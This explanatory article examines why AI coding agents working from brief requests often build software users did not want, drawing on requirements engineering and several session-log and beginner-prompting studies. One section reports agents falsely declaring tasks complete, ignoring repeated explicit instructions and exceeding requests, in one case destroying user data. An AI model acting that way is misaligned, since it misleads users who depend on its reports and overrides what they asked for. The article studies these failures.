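# Why software built by AI from short requests often misses what the user wanted

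## What a short request leaves undecided

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and changes a program's files over many steps, with little human input between them. Examples include Claude Code and the agents in Cursor and Replit. The user describes the program in ordinary language, the agent builds it, and the user checks whether the result meets their needs. People who have never learned to program can therefore get an app or a web page, often by writing only a sentence or two. The result often runs well but isn't what they wanted.

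The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy named this way of working "vibe coding" in February 2025. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 266 academic and practitioner sources on it and defines the term in two senses. In the loose sense, a person states an intention mainly in natural language, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) writes and revises the code. In the strict sense, which is Karpathy's, the person also reads little or none of the code and accepts or rejects it by how it behaves. "Vibe coding" below has the strict sense, the only one open to a non-expert. A non-expert here is a person without programming training, who may still be an expert in something else, as a hairdresser knows far more about running a salon than most programmers do. Much of the literature is about other users. Of the 239 sources that Siddeeq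 and colleagues used to establish what the term means, 33 (14%) present vibe coding as development by non-programmers.

Software engineers had terms for this problem long before there were AI agents. A requirement is a condition that the finished software must meet for its user to accept it. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the profession's handbook, also includes conditions that contracts, standards or regulators impose. A specification is a written statement of the requirements, from a sentence to a long document, so even a one-line request is a very brief specification. An underspecified request leaves some requirements unstated, so several different programs would fit its words. The specification gap is the difference between the requirements stated in the request and those the software must meet.

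### A booking page for a hair salon

In an invented example, the owner of a salon with three stylists types, "Make a page where my customers can book an appointment at my hair salon." Here are ten things the request leaves undecided, with two possible answers to each.

| Open choice | One page that fits the sentence | Another page that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Double bookings | One customer per time slot | Up to three at once, one per stylist |
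| Length of a visit | Always 30 minutes | 30 minutes for a cut, two hours for colouring |
| Opening hours | Monday to Friday, nine to five | Tuesday to Saturday, late on Thursdays |
| Stylist | The salon assigns one | The customer picks one |
| Confirmation | The booking stands at once | The owner approves it first |
| Cancellations | By telephone only | Online, up to 24 hours before |
| Who sees the data | All staff see every customer's number | Each stylist sees only their own customers |
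| Notice to the salon | An email for each booking | An entry in the salon's existing calendar |
| Payment | At the salon | A deposit online |
| Phone layout | A month calendar, shrunk to fit | A short list of free times |

If each of the ten open questions has only two possible answers, 2^10 = 1,024 different pages fit the request. The *SWEBOK Guide* lists incompleteness and ambiguity as the two main problems with requirements in real projects. This request is incomplete because it never mentions cancellations, and ambiguous because "book" could mean taking a slot or asking for one. Ten is also an undercount, because each requirement generally leads to many design decisions, and each of those leads to many more in the code.

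Suppose the agent guesses without asking, and each guess independently has a 90% chance of matching what the owner wants. The chance of getting all n choices right is p^n, where p is the accuracy on each choice. For ten choices that is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the owner will find something wrong roughly two times in three. Usually at most one guess will be wrong, since the chance of exactly one wrong guess is 39% and the chance of two or more is 26%. With twenty choices, the chance of a fully right page falls to 12%. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten choices right, the agent would need to be right about 99% of the time on each.

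The same calculation shows how much a more detailed request helps. Each requirement that the owner states and the agent follows removes one factor from the product. If the owner settles five of the ten, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or 59%.

The 90% figure is invented, and researchers have to count objections in recorded sessions to learn how often real users object. The guesses are also probably not independent. An agent that wrongly assumes a salon has one stylist will probably get double bookings, the choice of stylist and the staff's access to data wrong together. When errors cluster like this, a fully correct page becomes more likely (up to 90%), but pages with errors tend to have more of them. The calculation also treats every wrong guess as a failure, though a real owner may not care how the notices arrive. If the guesses are independent, an owner who cares about only four of the ten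 choices gets an acceptable page 66% of the time.

### Bugs and mismatches

If the page's "Confirm" button does nothing, that is a bug, because the program doesn't do what it was written to do. If the button works but customers can cancel five minutes before their appointment, that is a mismatch, because nothing is broken but the owner still cannot use the page. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* traces the distinction to two questions that the software engineer Barry Boehm asked in 1984: "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?"

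It can be hard to distinguish a bug from a wrong guess about what the user wanted. The *SWEBOK Guide* describes a bug as an observable difference between what the software is intended to do and what it does, but the result depends on whose intention is the standard. If it is the owner's, every mismatch is a bug. If it is the builder's, an agent's wrong guess about cancellations becomes the standard for judging its own work. *Intent Formalization* (2026) avoids the difficulty by using a broader term, the "intent gap", for the distance between what a user means and what a program does, which covers both kinds of failure.

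Bugs and mismatches are still worth separating because they are found in different ways. A bug often produces an error message, and an agent that runs its own code can find and repair it without the user. There is no error message for a mismatch, and any tests the agent writes will pass because they are based on the same guesses as the page. Somebody who knows the salon has to notice the mismatch, and will do so only when they try to cancel something.

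A non-expert often cannot tell whether a coding agent implemented a rule incorrectly or left it out. In January 2026, researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab described nine recurring failure patterns in five coding agents. The most serious and common ones concerned error handling and "business logic", the rules of the user's own trade as the program applies them. These failures are often silent because the code appears to run even though the app does not do what the user asked. For example, if two customers arrive at ten o'clock for the same stylist, a salon owner who does not read code cannot tell whether the agent wrote a faulty check against double bookings or never wrote one.

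### Where the missing requirement was

A requirement can be absent from a request for three different reasons.

The user may know a requirement but not state it. The salon is closed on Mondays, but the owner has known this for so long that they don't think to mention it. The *SWEBOK Guide* warns engineers that users leave important things unstated and that many requirements are tacit. The introduction to the book *Exploring Requirements*, on the site of its publisher Dorset House, describes experiments on how programmers respond to what people ask of them, which found that people who state what they want are quite likely to get it. Human developers can uncover unstated requirements by interviewing users, watching them work, and sometimes learning the job for a while. A developer who visited the salon would see the sign on the door, but an agent that has only the request and asks no questions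 can't find out about the Monday closing.

A request may also leave out a requirement because the user does not know about it. Two customers can press "Confirm" in the same second, and the law may restrict how long a business keeps telephone numbers. An owner who has never heard of either problem cannot mention it in even a long, careful request but, if somebody explained it, would agree at once that the software should handle it.

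The last possibility is that the user forms the wish only after seeing a result. The owner looks at a good calendar and realises that customers ought to see the stylists' faces. The owner did not have that requirement before seeing the calendar, so nobody had withheld it and no expert could have supplied it.

Boehm (1988), in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement*, recommended building software in growing increments when users cannot describe what they need and say only, "I'll know it when I see it." Boehm argued that completing the requirements document before any design or code had led projects to write elaborate specifications of interactive interfaces they poorly understood, and then large quantities of unusable code. For small business applications built with the high-level tools of the day, Boehm thought elaborate specifications were clearly unnecessary. Boehm (2000),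 in *Spiral Development*, used the acronym IKIWISI for the users' phrase and argued more generally that people usually cannot know the requirements for a new interactive system before it is implemented.

The 2000 report also describes a government organisation that hired the contractor TRW in the early 1980s to build an information system for more than a thousand users. The contract required a response time under one second, largely because of user surveys. After two thousand pages of requirements, the architects found that only a custom design with more than 25 super-minicomputers could meet this limit, at a cost of nearly $100 million. The two parties then built a prototype and let people try it. A four-second response satisfied users 90% of the time, and a system with that response time would cost $30 million. A specification can therefore include requirements that users mostly don't need,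 as well as omit ones they do, and in this case the users learned this by trying the prototype.

In 2026 the essayist Venkatesh Rao restated the idea for coding agents in *Intentions have a surprising amount of detail*. While moving an old blog into an archive site with Claude, Rao made hundreds of decisions over 16 sessions and found that the high-level goal had settled very few of them. Rao concludes that the goal is not fully defined until the project is done, and that "one-shotting", getting the whole program from a single prompt, is a myth for any truly complex intention. Boehm's idea was that the user recognises the right thing when it appears, and Rao adds that each finished piece also opens choices nobody faced before.

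The evidence is one person's experience, and Rao enjoys this sort of control, which a busy salon owner may not. The qualification about complexity also matters a good deal. A page that splits a restaurant bill might have three open choices. If the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it has a 73% chance of getting all three right, so one prompt will often be enough. Rao also grants that users don't care about many decisions, but thinks these are not all low-level ones that could simply be left to the agent.

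Rao writes both of preferences that the work reveals and of decisions that the work creates. The argument leaves this distinction unclear, but it affects what anyone should do about mismatches. If the owner already liked photographs, a good interviewer could have found that out before the agent built anything, and the requirement was known but unsaid. If the calendar created the preference, no interview would have helped, and the owner needed to see a draft. The complaint sounds the same in both cases. To tell them apart, somebody would have to ask the owner beforehand and then check whether the answer stays the same after the owner sees the finished page.

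### How programmers find out what they want

For *Vibe coding*, Sarkar and Drosos (2025) searched YouTube and Twitch in March and April 2025 for recordings of people who described their own activity as vibe coding. They collected 35 videos and kept the five that showed someone thinking aloud while working through most of a serious project, with little editing. The five videos run 8 hours and 27 minutes. Two of them show halves of the same project, so the analysis covers four people, all of whom could program. They were making an animated diagram, new features for a gaming site, a chat application that answers questions about code, and a site that helps international students apply for jobs.

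All four programmers worked in a cycle. They set a goal, prompted the model, looked over the code, accepted or rejected it, ran the application, and noted what was wrong or could be better. Then they wrote a more precise prompt or fixed the code by hand, and started again. They looked over the code quickly. One accepted a large set of changes within two seconds, judging them by their general shape.

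Most of the people in the videos had a goal before they started, and some had planned much more. The developer of the job site had chosen the main functions, the technology, the login method and the way to make money before any code existed. But in every video the ideas grew during the work. The developer of the chat application realized it needed a stop button only while using it. The job-site developer deleted a "completion rate" box that the model had added unasked, and noticed that there was no login button. The maker of the diagram decided to animate it after seeing the still version. The gaming-site developer, stuck on how to describe a feature for matching players, wondered how the AI could deliver the right thing "if I don't even know?" Even these people, who plan software competently, started with an aim and worked out a good part of the detail later.

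Vagueness was sometimes deliberate. The chat-application developer started with very brief prompts and added detail only when the result was wrong. This is a sensible way to save effort for someone who can easily spot a wrong result. The gaming-site developer came to prefer longer prompts, which left the model less room for error.

An omitted detail can take more than one extra prompt to correct, though. In a video outside the final five, a user building an exchange-rate application asked for historical rates but didn't say they wanted a range of dates. The model built a picker for a single date, and the user found that good enough. Later the same user explicitly asked for a date range in another part of the application, and the new code still fetched one date. Sarkar and Drosos use the term "context momentum" for the way early guesses that the user lets pass steer what the model builds later.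 The user believed the first guess caused the later error, and Sarkar and Drosos inferred the same, but nobody tested this by rerunning the session with the range stated at the start.

Five videos from the first weeks of the practice are a small sample, and the people in them were performing for an audience. One skipped a test on camera to keep things moving. The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, are long out of date, so the particular errors are weak evidence about current agents. How the programmers' own ideas grew depends less on the model. The largest gap is the lack of non-programmers, and Sarkar and Drosos say they do not know how one would cope. Two steps of the cycle, reviewing the code and fixing it by hand, need skills that a non-expert lacks. When the gaming-site developer got code that was close to right, she accepted it and finished the job herself, but the salon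 owner has to describe whatever is still wrong in another message.

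## Recorded sessions: how often users object, and who succeeds

When a user tells a coding agent that something is wrong, the complaint stays in the session record, next to the work that prompted it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected such records from public projects on GitHub, where many programmers keep their projects. The developers of these projects had installed Entire.io, a tool that saves conversations with an agent and links them to the resulting commit (a saved set of changes to the project's files). The tool also marks whether the agent or a person wrote each line of a commit. The first release, in April 2026, held almost 6,000 sessions from 205 projects, with more than 63,000 user messages. By September the collection had more than three times as many sessions, from 707 projects and 589 users.

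These users are early adopters whose projects are public. About 16% of the sessions come from the project in which Entire.io's developers build the logging tool itself. People who keep a project on GitHub and install a logging tool are rarely non-experts, so the data mostly show how programmers work with agents. The data also leave out the worst failures, because the tool stores a conversation along with a commit, and users who throw away everything the agent made have nothing to commit.

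In the April data, the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed lines in 40.8% of sessions and none of them in 22.7%, while both the user and the agent contributed in the remaining 36.5%. When the agent wrote none of the committed lines, users had it explain code, look for bugs or manage versions. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed lines rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the latest months of the September data.

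Baumann and colleagues identified these sessions, which they call vibe coding, by who wrote the lines, so the group includes both developers who read every line but change none and people who never look at the code. Many of the users evidently paid attention. In the April data, a language model that sorted users by their behaviour labelled 47% of these sessions "expert nitpicker", meaning the user knew the subject well, kept to one goal and gave exact technical corrections.

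### How often users object

Pushback is a user's message that corrects, rejects, interrupts or redirects the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues count interruptions, where the user stops the agent while it is working, separately from objections made after it finishes. They sort the later objections into three kinds. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or changes the direction. In a rejection, the user refuses or undoes the work without saying what should replace it. In a failure report, the user says the result doesn't work.

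In the September data, Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back afterwards in 45.7%, together about half of all turns. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. The April version of the paper reported about 5% and 39%. Both rates stayed fairly steady from January to September, so the higher pushback rate in the September data probably reflects the projects added to the collection more than any change in users' patience. In the April version, users also pushed back about equally often whether the agent had written all of the code or none of it.

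The recorded objections are often mundane. One user asked for a change to a README, the text file that introduces a project, and stopped the agent when it started running installation commands instead. Another pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked. A third was told that a feature was fixed, saw that it was still broken, and sent a screenshot. In one of the worst sessions, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite the user's repeated corrections.

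Users also reject work without writing anything. In April, 44.3% of the lines that agents produced ended up in a commit, and most of the rest was code that users chose to leave out. By September the share had risen to 59.4%.

The 45.7% is approximate because a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, labelled the messages. On 100 messages that two researchers had labelled by hand, it correctly separated pushback from ordinary messages 79% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other on 94%. If all of the model's errors were ordinary messages labelled as pushback, the true rate could be as low as 25%. If they were all pushback labelled as ordinary, it could be as high as 67%. If the model mislabels both kinds of message equally often, the true rate is about 43%.

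The model's instructions for what to count as pushback matter more for the specification gap. A change of mind counts as a correction, so "on second thought, skip the tests" is pushback even when the agent did nothing wrong. "Change the button color to blue" counts as an ordinary next step, although the user may have wanted blue from the start. If the salon owner looked at the booking page and wrote "make colouring appointments two hours long", the owner would be adding a requirement missing from the original request, but the model would probably not count it as pushback. Failure reports are mostly about bugs. The pushback rate therefore includes many objections unrelated to an incomplete request and leaves out many polite messages that supply missing requirements.

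Users often add or change requirements after their opening message. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, found that 87.6% of the tasks they rebuilt from recorded sessions relied on something the user added, clarified or revised later.

How often users object also depends on the kind of work. Baumann and colleagues grouped users' messages by topic into 20 clusters. Work on the visible parts of websites and apps had a pushback rate of 74%, which tied for the highest. (The other cluster at 74% came mostly from Entire.io's own project.) The high rate is bad news for non-experts, who mostly ask for pages and apps. Anyone can see when a page looks wrong, and people have strong opinions about how pages should look. The 74% can be compared with the rates for other clusters, but not directly with the 45.7% for all messages, because the analysis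 left out messages shorter than 30 characters, which would include many like "yes" and "go on".

Users often step in just before the agent starts building. In plan mode, the agent writes a plan before it changes any files. The step that ends plan mode makes up 0.1% of agents' actions in the data, yet it was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. A user who objects at that point has spent a few minutes reading, and no code has to be undone. Agents rarely created such an opportunity by asking questions. In the April data, Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in 1.4% of turns.

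*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested whether an agent serves users better when it avoids the actions they object to. The study turned 89 recorded sessions into simulated users, language models that play the original user with the same goals and reasons for objecting. An agent then redid each task, in some runs told to repeat the actions that had drawn objections and in others told to avoid them. Avoiding them gave the better result in 52 tasks and the worse one in 23. Some of that advantage is built in, because the score is higher when the agent needs fewer messages from the user. In a separate test of five models on 58 tasks, which model ranked best depended on how the users had steered, for example whether they gave details at the start or only as situations came up.

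### What goes wrong

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted objections by what the agent had done. It combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had exported using SpecStory, another logging tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Most of the SpecStory sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, where developers tend to control the work more closely. The SWE-chat sessions took place in the terminal (a text window), where users tend to give the agent larger tasks.

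GPT-5.4 searched each session for episodes in which a user's objection showed that the agent had departed from what the user had said or meant. In a second pass, the model rejected 46% of the 29,896 candidates, for example because nobody had complained or the log did not contain the evidence, which left 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and accepted 93% as genuine.

This stricter method gives a much lower rate, about 0.05 episodes per user message in the terminal sessions Tang and colleagues studied. Most of those sessions come from the same SWE-chat data in which Baumann's team found pushback in 39% of turns, a rate about eight times as high. Tang's rate is lower because the team counted several complaints about one problem as a single episode, excluded cases where the user had changed their mind, and discarded anything doubtful in the second pass. The higher figure is the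 better guide to how often users are dissatisfied, and the lower one to how often an agent demonstrably got it wrong. Neither can replace the invented 90% accuracy in the salon calculation, because nobody counted how many open choices the agent settled correctly.

The episodes fall into seven forms. The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can take several forms.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
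|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | The user wanted one database column to accept empty values, and the agent turned this into a full migration |
| Misread what the user meant | 27.0% | The user asked for pagination and got a page that scrolls without end |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | The agent declared a task complete, and the user then hit an error from a missing database column |
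| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | A new test expected the wrong year |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | The agent blamed outdated settings for errors in the project's own files |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | The user asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the format |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | The agent wrote a command in a form that the user's system does not accept |

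The pagination episode shows a specification gap, which is a request that leaves something important open. The user wrote "could we paginate?", which can mean numbered pages or a page that loads more as the reader scrolls. The agent built the scrolling version, and the user then asked how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues traced 44% of the episodes where the agent misread the user to gaps like this.

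Across all episodes, however, underspecified instructions account for only 15.4% of the causes. The share rises to about a fifth after excluding the 26.9% of episodes whose cause cannot be determined from the log. This is evidence against the idea that short requests explain most of the trouble with coding agents.

The share is probably higher among non-experts, because the people in these logs are developers, who know which details an agent needs. An episode also requires a complaint, so a user who calmly adds a missing detail isn't counted. Causes are hard to judge as well. Two human experts agreed on them 65% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final verdict 72% of the time. The logs don't show how much higher the share would be for a non-expert such as a salon owner.

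In the most common form, which made up 38.3% of the episodes, the user had stated the requirement and the agent broke it anyway. Agents ignored requests to stop asking for confirmation, or to mark a task as done only after the user had approved it, even when the user repeated them. The salon calculation assumed that each requirement the owner states, and the agent follows, removes one chance of error, so longer requests help less if agents often break stated requirements. The study cannot show how often they do, because it counts only the instructions that agents broke.

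False reports of success hurt non-experts more than developers, because someone who does not read code depends on the agent's account and whatever they can test by clicking around. In more than a fifth of the episodes, that account was wrong. The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so agents were getting better overall. But instruction violations and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes, while the share involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank.

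In 90.5% of episodes, the only harm to the user was wasted effort and lost trust. In another 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build. Eleven of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer who wanted a login without passwords reported that the agent's changes had destroyed existing users' data.

In 9.3% of the episodes, the conversation shows how the problem ended. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the user objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The share of self-corrections is low partly because the method doesn't count mistakes that the agent catches before the user complains. The 5.5% is probably too low, since developers often repair code without mentioning it. A non-expert can't take over, so they have to keep objecting or accept the software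 as it is.

### Who succeeds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much larger group of about 235,000 people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about each. The researchers saw only totals, and nobody at the company read individual transcripts for the study.

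The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and divided them into planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Nearly all of the ten open choices about the salon page are planning decisions, but the 70% figure may overstate how many such choices users make, because the model could list only decisions that show up in the transcript. If an agent lets customers cancel at any time and never mentions it, the model may well not list a decision about cancellations.

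The model also rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and which of the two tended to correct the other. The rating doesn't depend on job titles. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but states exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the month-end case it mishandles. That accountant rates as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner.

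The model rated success by whether the user had wholly or partly done what they set out to do. Success counted as "verified" only if the model also found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a commit that matched the work, passing tests, or the user saying that the result was right. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. It then compared users at different levels who matched on type of work, subject, month, and whether they had a software job, and whose work had a similar estimated value.

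| Outcome | Novice | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

"Trouble" means verified evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing, or a frustrated user. "Abandoned" means that the model classified the session as a failure and Claude had written no code. Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, and mastery adds little.

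Novices also did worse on the looser measure of success. Their sessions fell short of even partial success 23% of the time, compared with 8–9% for users at intermediate level and above. The gap in verified success may exist only because novices leave less evidence. Programmers routinely commit code and run automated tests, while a beginner may close the window without comment once the page is right. The looser measure is less open to this objection.

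Troubled sessions are harder to compare, because experts run into trouble less often and on harder problems. By Anthropic's price estimates, the work in an expert's troubled session was worth about twice as much, on average, as the work in a novice's. Harder problems should make experts recover less often, so the difference in difficulty probably does not explain why they recover more often. But a novice who gets stuck on a routine task may be having a worse session than the average novice.

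Anthropic also found that, in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that managing people may be good practice for directing an agent, though managers may also just be more likely to say when they get what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

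### Subject knowledge or a better request?

Anthropic concludes that knowing the subject matters more than being able to code for steering Claude to success. If so, the salon owner is in a good position. But the expertise rating can't establish this, because it depends partly on how precisely the user words directions. The accountant in the example earns the top rating by stating the rules exactly, which amounts to writing a good specification. Another accountant who knows the same rules but types "reconcile these accounts" shows little of that knowledge and would probably get a lower rating. The table of outcomes could look the same even if subject knowledge made no difference and success depended entirely on precise requests.

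How well a session went may also affect the user's expertise rating. The model rated expertise from the session transcript, which showed what went well or badly. A user whose agent keeps failing will repeat vague complaints and have fewer good catches to show. The same user might look like an expert in a session that went smoothly. Because the same model rated both success and expertise from the same text, the ratings are likely to agree to some extent, whether or not expertise leads to success.

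Another of the study's results shows how much the gap between novices and experts can shrink once other factors are controlled for. In a typical novice session, each message led Claude to take about five actions and write 600 words, against 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that makes roughly 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the words, down from 2.4 times and more than five times. The success rates in the table already include similar controls, but controlling for the type of task can't separate what users know from how well they write it down.

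The comparison of occupations is better evidence that a software job isn't necessary, since it does not use the expertise rating. The model inferred occupations in about 70% of sessions, from clues in the transcript such as file names and vocabulary. The comparison is weaker evidence about people who have never programmed, because a biologist who has written analysis scripts for ten years counts as working outside software, as does a lawyer who taught themselves to program. Such people are probably more likely than their colleagues to try a coding agent.

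The restriction to sessions that produced code also excludes every abandoned session, because a session counts as abandoned only if it contains no new code. This has little effect on the comparison. Across all sessions, the verified success rate is 30% for software workers and 26% for others, a gap of four points instead of five.

Success is hard to judge from a transcript, which is a problem for both datasets. Baumann and colleagues had two people rate sessions from 0 to 100, and the two raters' agreement was 0.50, where 1 is perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic also used, reached 0.60 against the humans' combined ratings. Anthropic used a different rating scale, so these figures don't apply directly to its data, but people who could read the whole conversation still often disagreed about how well it had gone. Transcripts also end before the software is put to real use, so a session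 would still count as a success if the booking app it produced double-booked a stylist a week later.

Anthropic says that it could not observe real-world outcomes, and that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard. It checked the model's labels against automatic logs where it could. Over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show changed code, which supports the labels for the kind of work but is little evidence for the labels for success. Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own model, and it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that people in any profession can use that product well. Outsiders can repeat the SWE-chat analysis but not this one, because the transcripts are private. Still, Anthropic published verified success rates of a third or less, while a firm interested only in advertising would probably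 have led with the 91%.

To separate the effect of knowledge from that of a precise request, researchers would have to measure people's knowledge outside the conversation, for instance with a test or a work history, and then compare people who know equally much but write different requests. Experiments with beginners come closer to this than any collection of logs. The difference matters for the salon owner, who knows the trade thoroughly but would probably still be rated a novice for a one-line request. If precise requests matter most, the owner could do better by writing down what they already know. If the rating mostly reflects an understanding of what software has to handle, such as two customers booking in the same second, a longer request would still leave that out.

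## What beginners write, and what models build from it

In an experiment, researchers can show every participant how the finished program should behave and then ask them to describe it. Because the researchers know all the requirements in advance, they can check each description against them.

### Describing a function from examples

Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024), in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, ran an experiment of this kind between March and July 2023. The 120 participants studied at three American institutions and had completed one introductory programming course but no later one. Each worked on eight of 48 small problems, similar to those in that course. For each problem, the student saw the name of a function (a piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) and several example inputs with the correct outputs. The student described the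 function in English, and Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote the code. The website then ran the code on the examples and showed which ones failed. Students could not edit the code, but they could revise the description and try again, or give up and move on.

A written task would have been easier to understand, but students might have pasted it into the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study of schoolchildren in which up to 49% of the prompts for harder problems were copies of the experts' instructions. Even students who rephrased the text would have borrowed its vocabulary and an expert's judgement about what to mention. Examples avoid both problems, but students had to work out the rule themselves, and a few examples can fit more than one rule. The researchers therefore accepted any program that passed the examples on screen. They also wrote their own description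 of every problem to confirm that Codex could solve it.

The website checked the code because beginners in another study had often accepted faulty programs and moved on, so researchers couldn't see how they would revise a failed description. The students had an advantage over the salon owner because they could see what the software was supposed to do and learned at once when it didn't do it.

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of descriptions from this experiment, reproduces one student's two attempts to describe a function that adds up a grocery bill. One example listed six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50 each, with a sales tax of 7%, and gave the answer as 15.44. The student told the model to multiply the second and third items in every entry, add up the results, and multiply the total by the tax rate plus one. This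 arithmetic is right, but it gives 15.4401, so the program failed the test. After seeing the failure, the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the next program passed. The example had shown a rounded answer from the start, and a cashier would round the total without thinking.

Codex produced a working program on only 24% of attempts, though students eventually solved 57% of the problems. One student succeeded on the 32nd try, and another gave up after 26. Problems about pieces of text were the easiest, with 74% eventually solved, and problems about sorting were the hardest, with 33%.

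The same description can produce different code each time, so a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also ran the descriptions repeatedly through a second model, StarCoder. Descriptions by students who had never programmed outside the course worked 17% of the time on average, compared with 24% for those who had. Students who were the first in their family to attend college also did worse, at 17% compared with 23% for other students. Neither mathematics courses nor the language students had spoken at home made a reliable difference.

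When a description failed, students usually made it longer. Among the 282 problems that took two or more attempts to solve, the successful description was about nine words longer than the first one. In interviews, 48 students said they had added detail, while five had reordered the text and four had removed something. Practice within the session didn't help, as students who met a problem at the end did no better on it than those who met it at the beginning.

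### What the students thought had gone wrong

The website represented the model as a cartoon cow called Charlie. In interviews, students most often complained that Charlie failed to understand (91 answers). They blamed the generated code in another 59 answers and mentioned their own lack of knowledge or skill in 41.

When asked how Charlie worked, 46 students guessed that it picked out keywords, and 16 of them imagined a kind of dictionary that matched each keyword to a piece of code. Thirteen described it as a translator between English and code, and 13 thought it worked through the description line by line. Only 19 compared it to ChatGPT or a similar coding model. A student who thinks a model looks up keywords would naturally respond to a failure by trying to find the right programming term, and several students tried to write more like programmers as the session went on.

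One student reported having more control after using "computerized words". But the student's example was a description that hadn't said the function returns something. Fixing this added both a technical term and a missing requirement, and the student credited the term.

Codex also made it hard for students to learn from their mistakes. Students resubmitted an unchanged description 107 times, and in 86 of those cases the new function differed from the previous one in more than trivial ways. More than half of the students had the opposite problem at least once, when they changed a description and got the same wrong code back. Nguyen and colleagues recorded 340 cases of a student giving up, and this second problem had occurred in 70 of them.

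### Missing information or wrong words

Lucchetti and colleagues tested the students' theory with 1,749 descriptions by 80 of the students. Replacing the wrong words should repair the descriptions if beginners fail because of their wording, but not if they fail because they leave things out.

To test the wording, the researchers marked every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as "list", "loop" and "return", in 953 descriptions. They then replaced the terms for one concept at a time with others that students commonly use, such as "whole numbers" for "integers", and left the rest of the text unchanged. Two newer models, both versions of Llama 3.1, wrote 200 programs for each description before and after the change.

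Most of the substitutions had little effect. Correcting the vocabulary of weak descriptions did not reliably improve the results. Some substitutions in the other direction did harm, such as replacing "return" with "print" or "list" with "set", but these changed the requirement as well as the style. For example, printing a result displays it on the screen but does not pass it back to the rest of the software.

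To study missing information, experienced teachers listed the "clues" for each problem, meaning the facts about its behaviour that a good description contains. The grocery bill problem had eight clues, including the rounding. For 303 sequences of attempts, the teachers then recorded which clues the student's first description included and what each later edit added, removed or reworded.

Final descriptions that contained every clue succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% for those missing at least one. Lucchetti and colleagues' claim that descriptions with missing clues almost always fail is therefore too strong. Some of the successes with missing clues came from students who had written the expected answers into the description, and in others the function's name supplied the missing clue.

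Students who kept getting the same wrong results rarely fixed them by rewording. Sequences in which a student returned to an earlier failure ended in success 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest. Three quarters of the edits in these loops added no new clue. One student's first description of the grocery bill left out two clues, including the rounding. The student made a trivial change, then added detail about the structure of the list, which was already clear, then supplied the other missing clue and gave up. Other students who reached the same point solved the problem by mentioning the rounding.

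The evidence about wording is stronger than the evidence about clues, because the researchers tested changes to the wording but did not add missing clues to failed descriptions to see whether these would then work. The teachers also drew up the lists of clues partly from what successful descriptions contained, which makes some link between clues and success inevitable. Still, an omitted rounding rule plainly explains why a program fails to round, and the loops suggest that students often couldn't see what they had left out even with the failed example in front of them.

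A complete description can also fail. One student asked for the total mass of the planets in a list that also held other objects, and the description included every clue. But the list was called "planets", and the model checked whether each object was in the list instead of whether it was a planet. An incomplete description can still pass the tests. In *StudentEval* (2023), the published collection of these descriptions, even successful descriptions led models to write several programs that behave differently.

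Codex is long obsolete, and a current model might well round a price without being told, so the success rates are out of date. The students' omissions depend less on the model, because they come from what people think they need to say. But the students were describing single functions of a few lines, while a non-expert today asks for a whole app.

### Building whole apps without seeing the code

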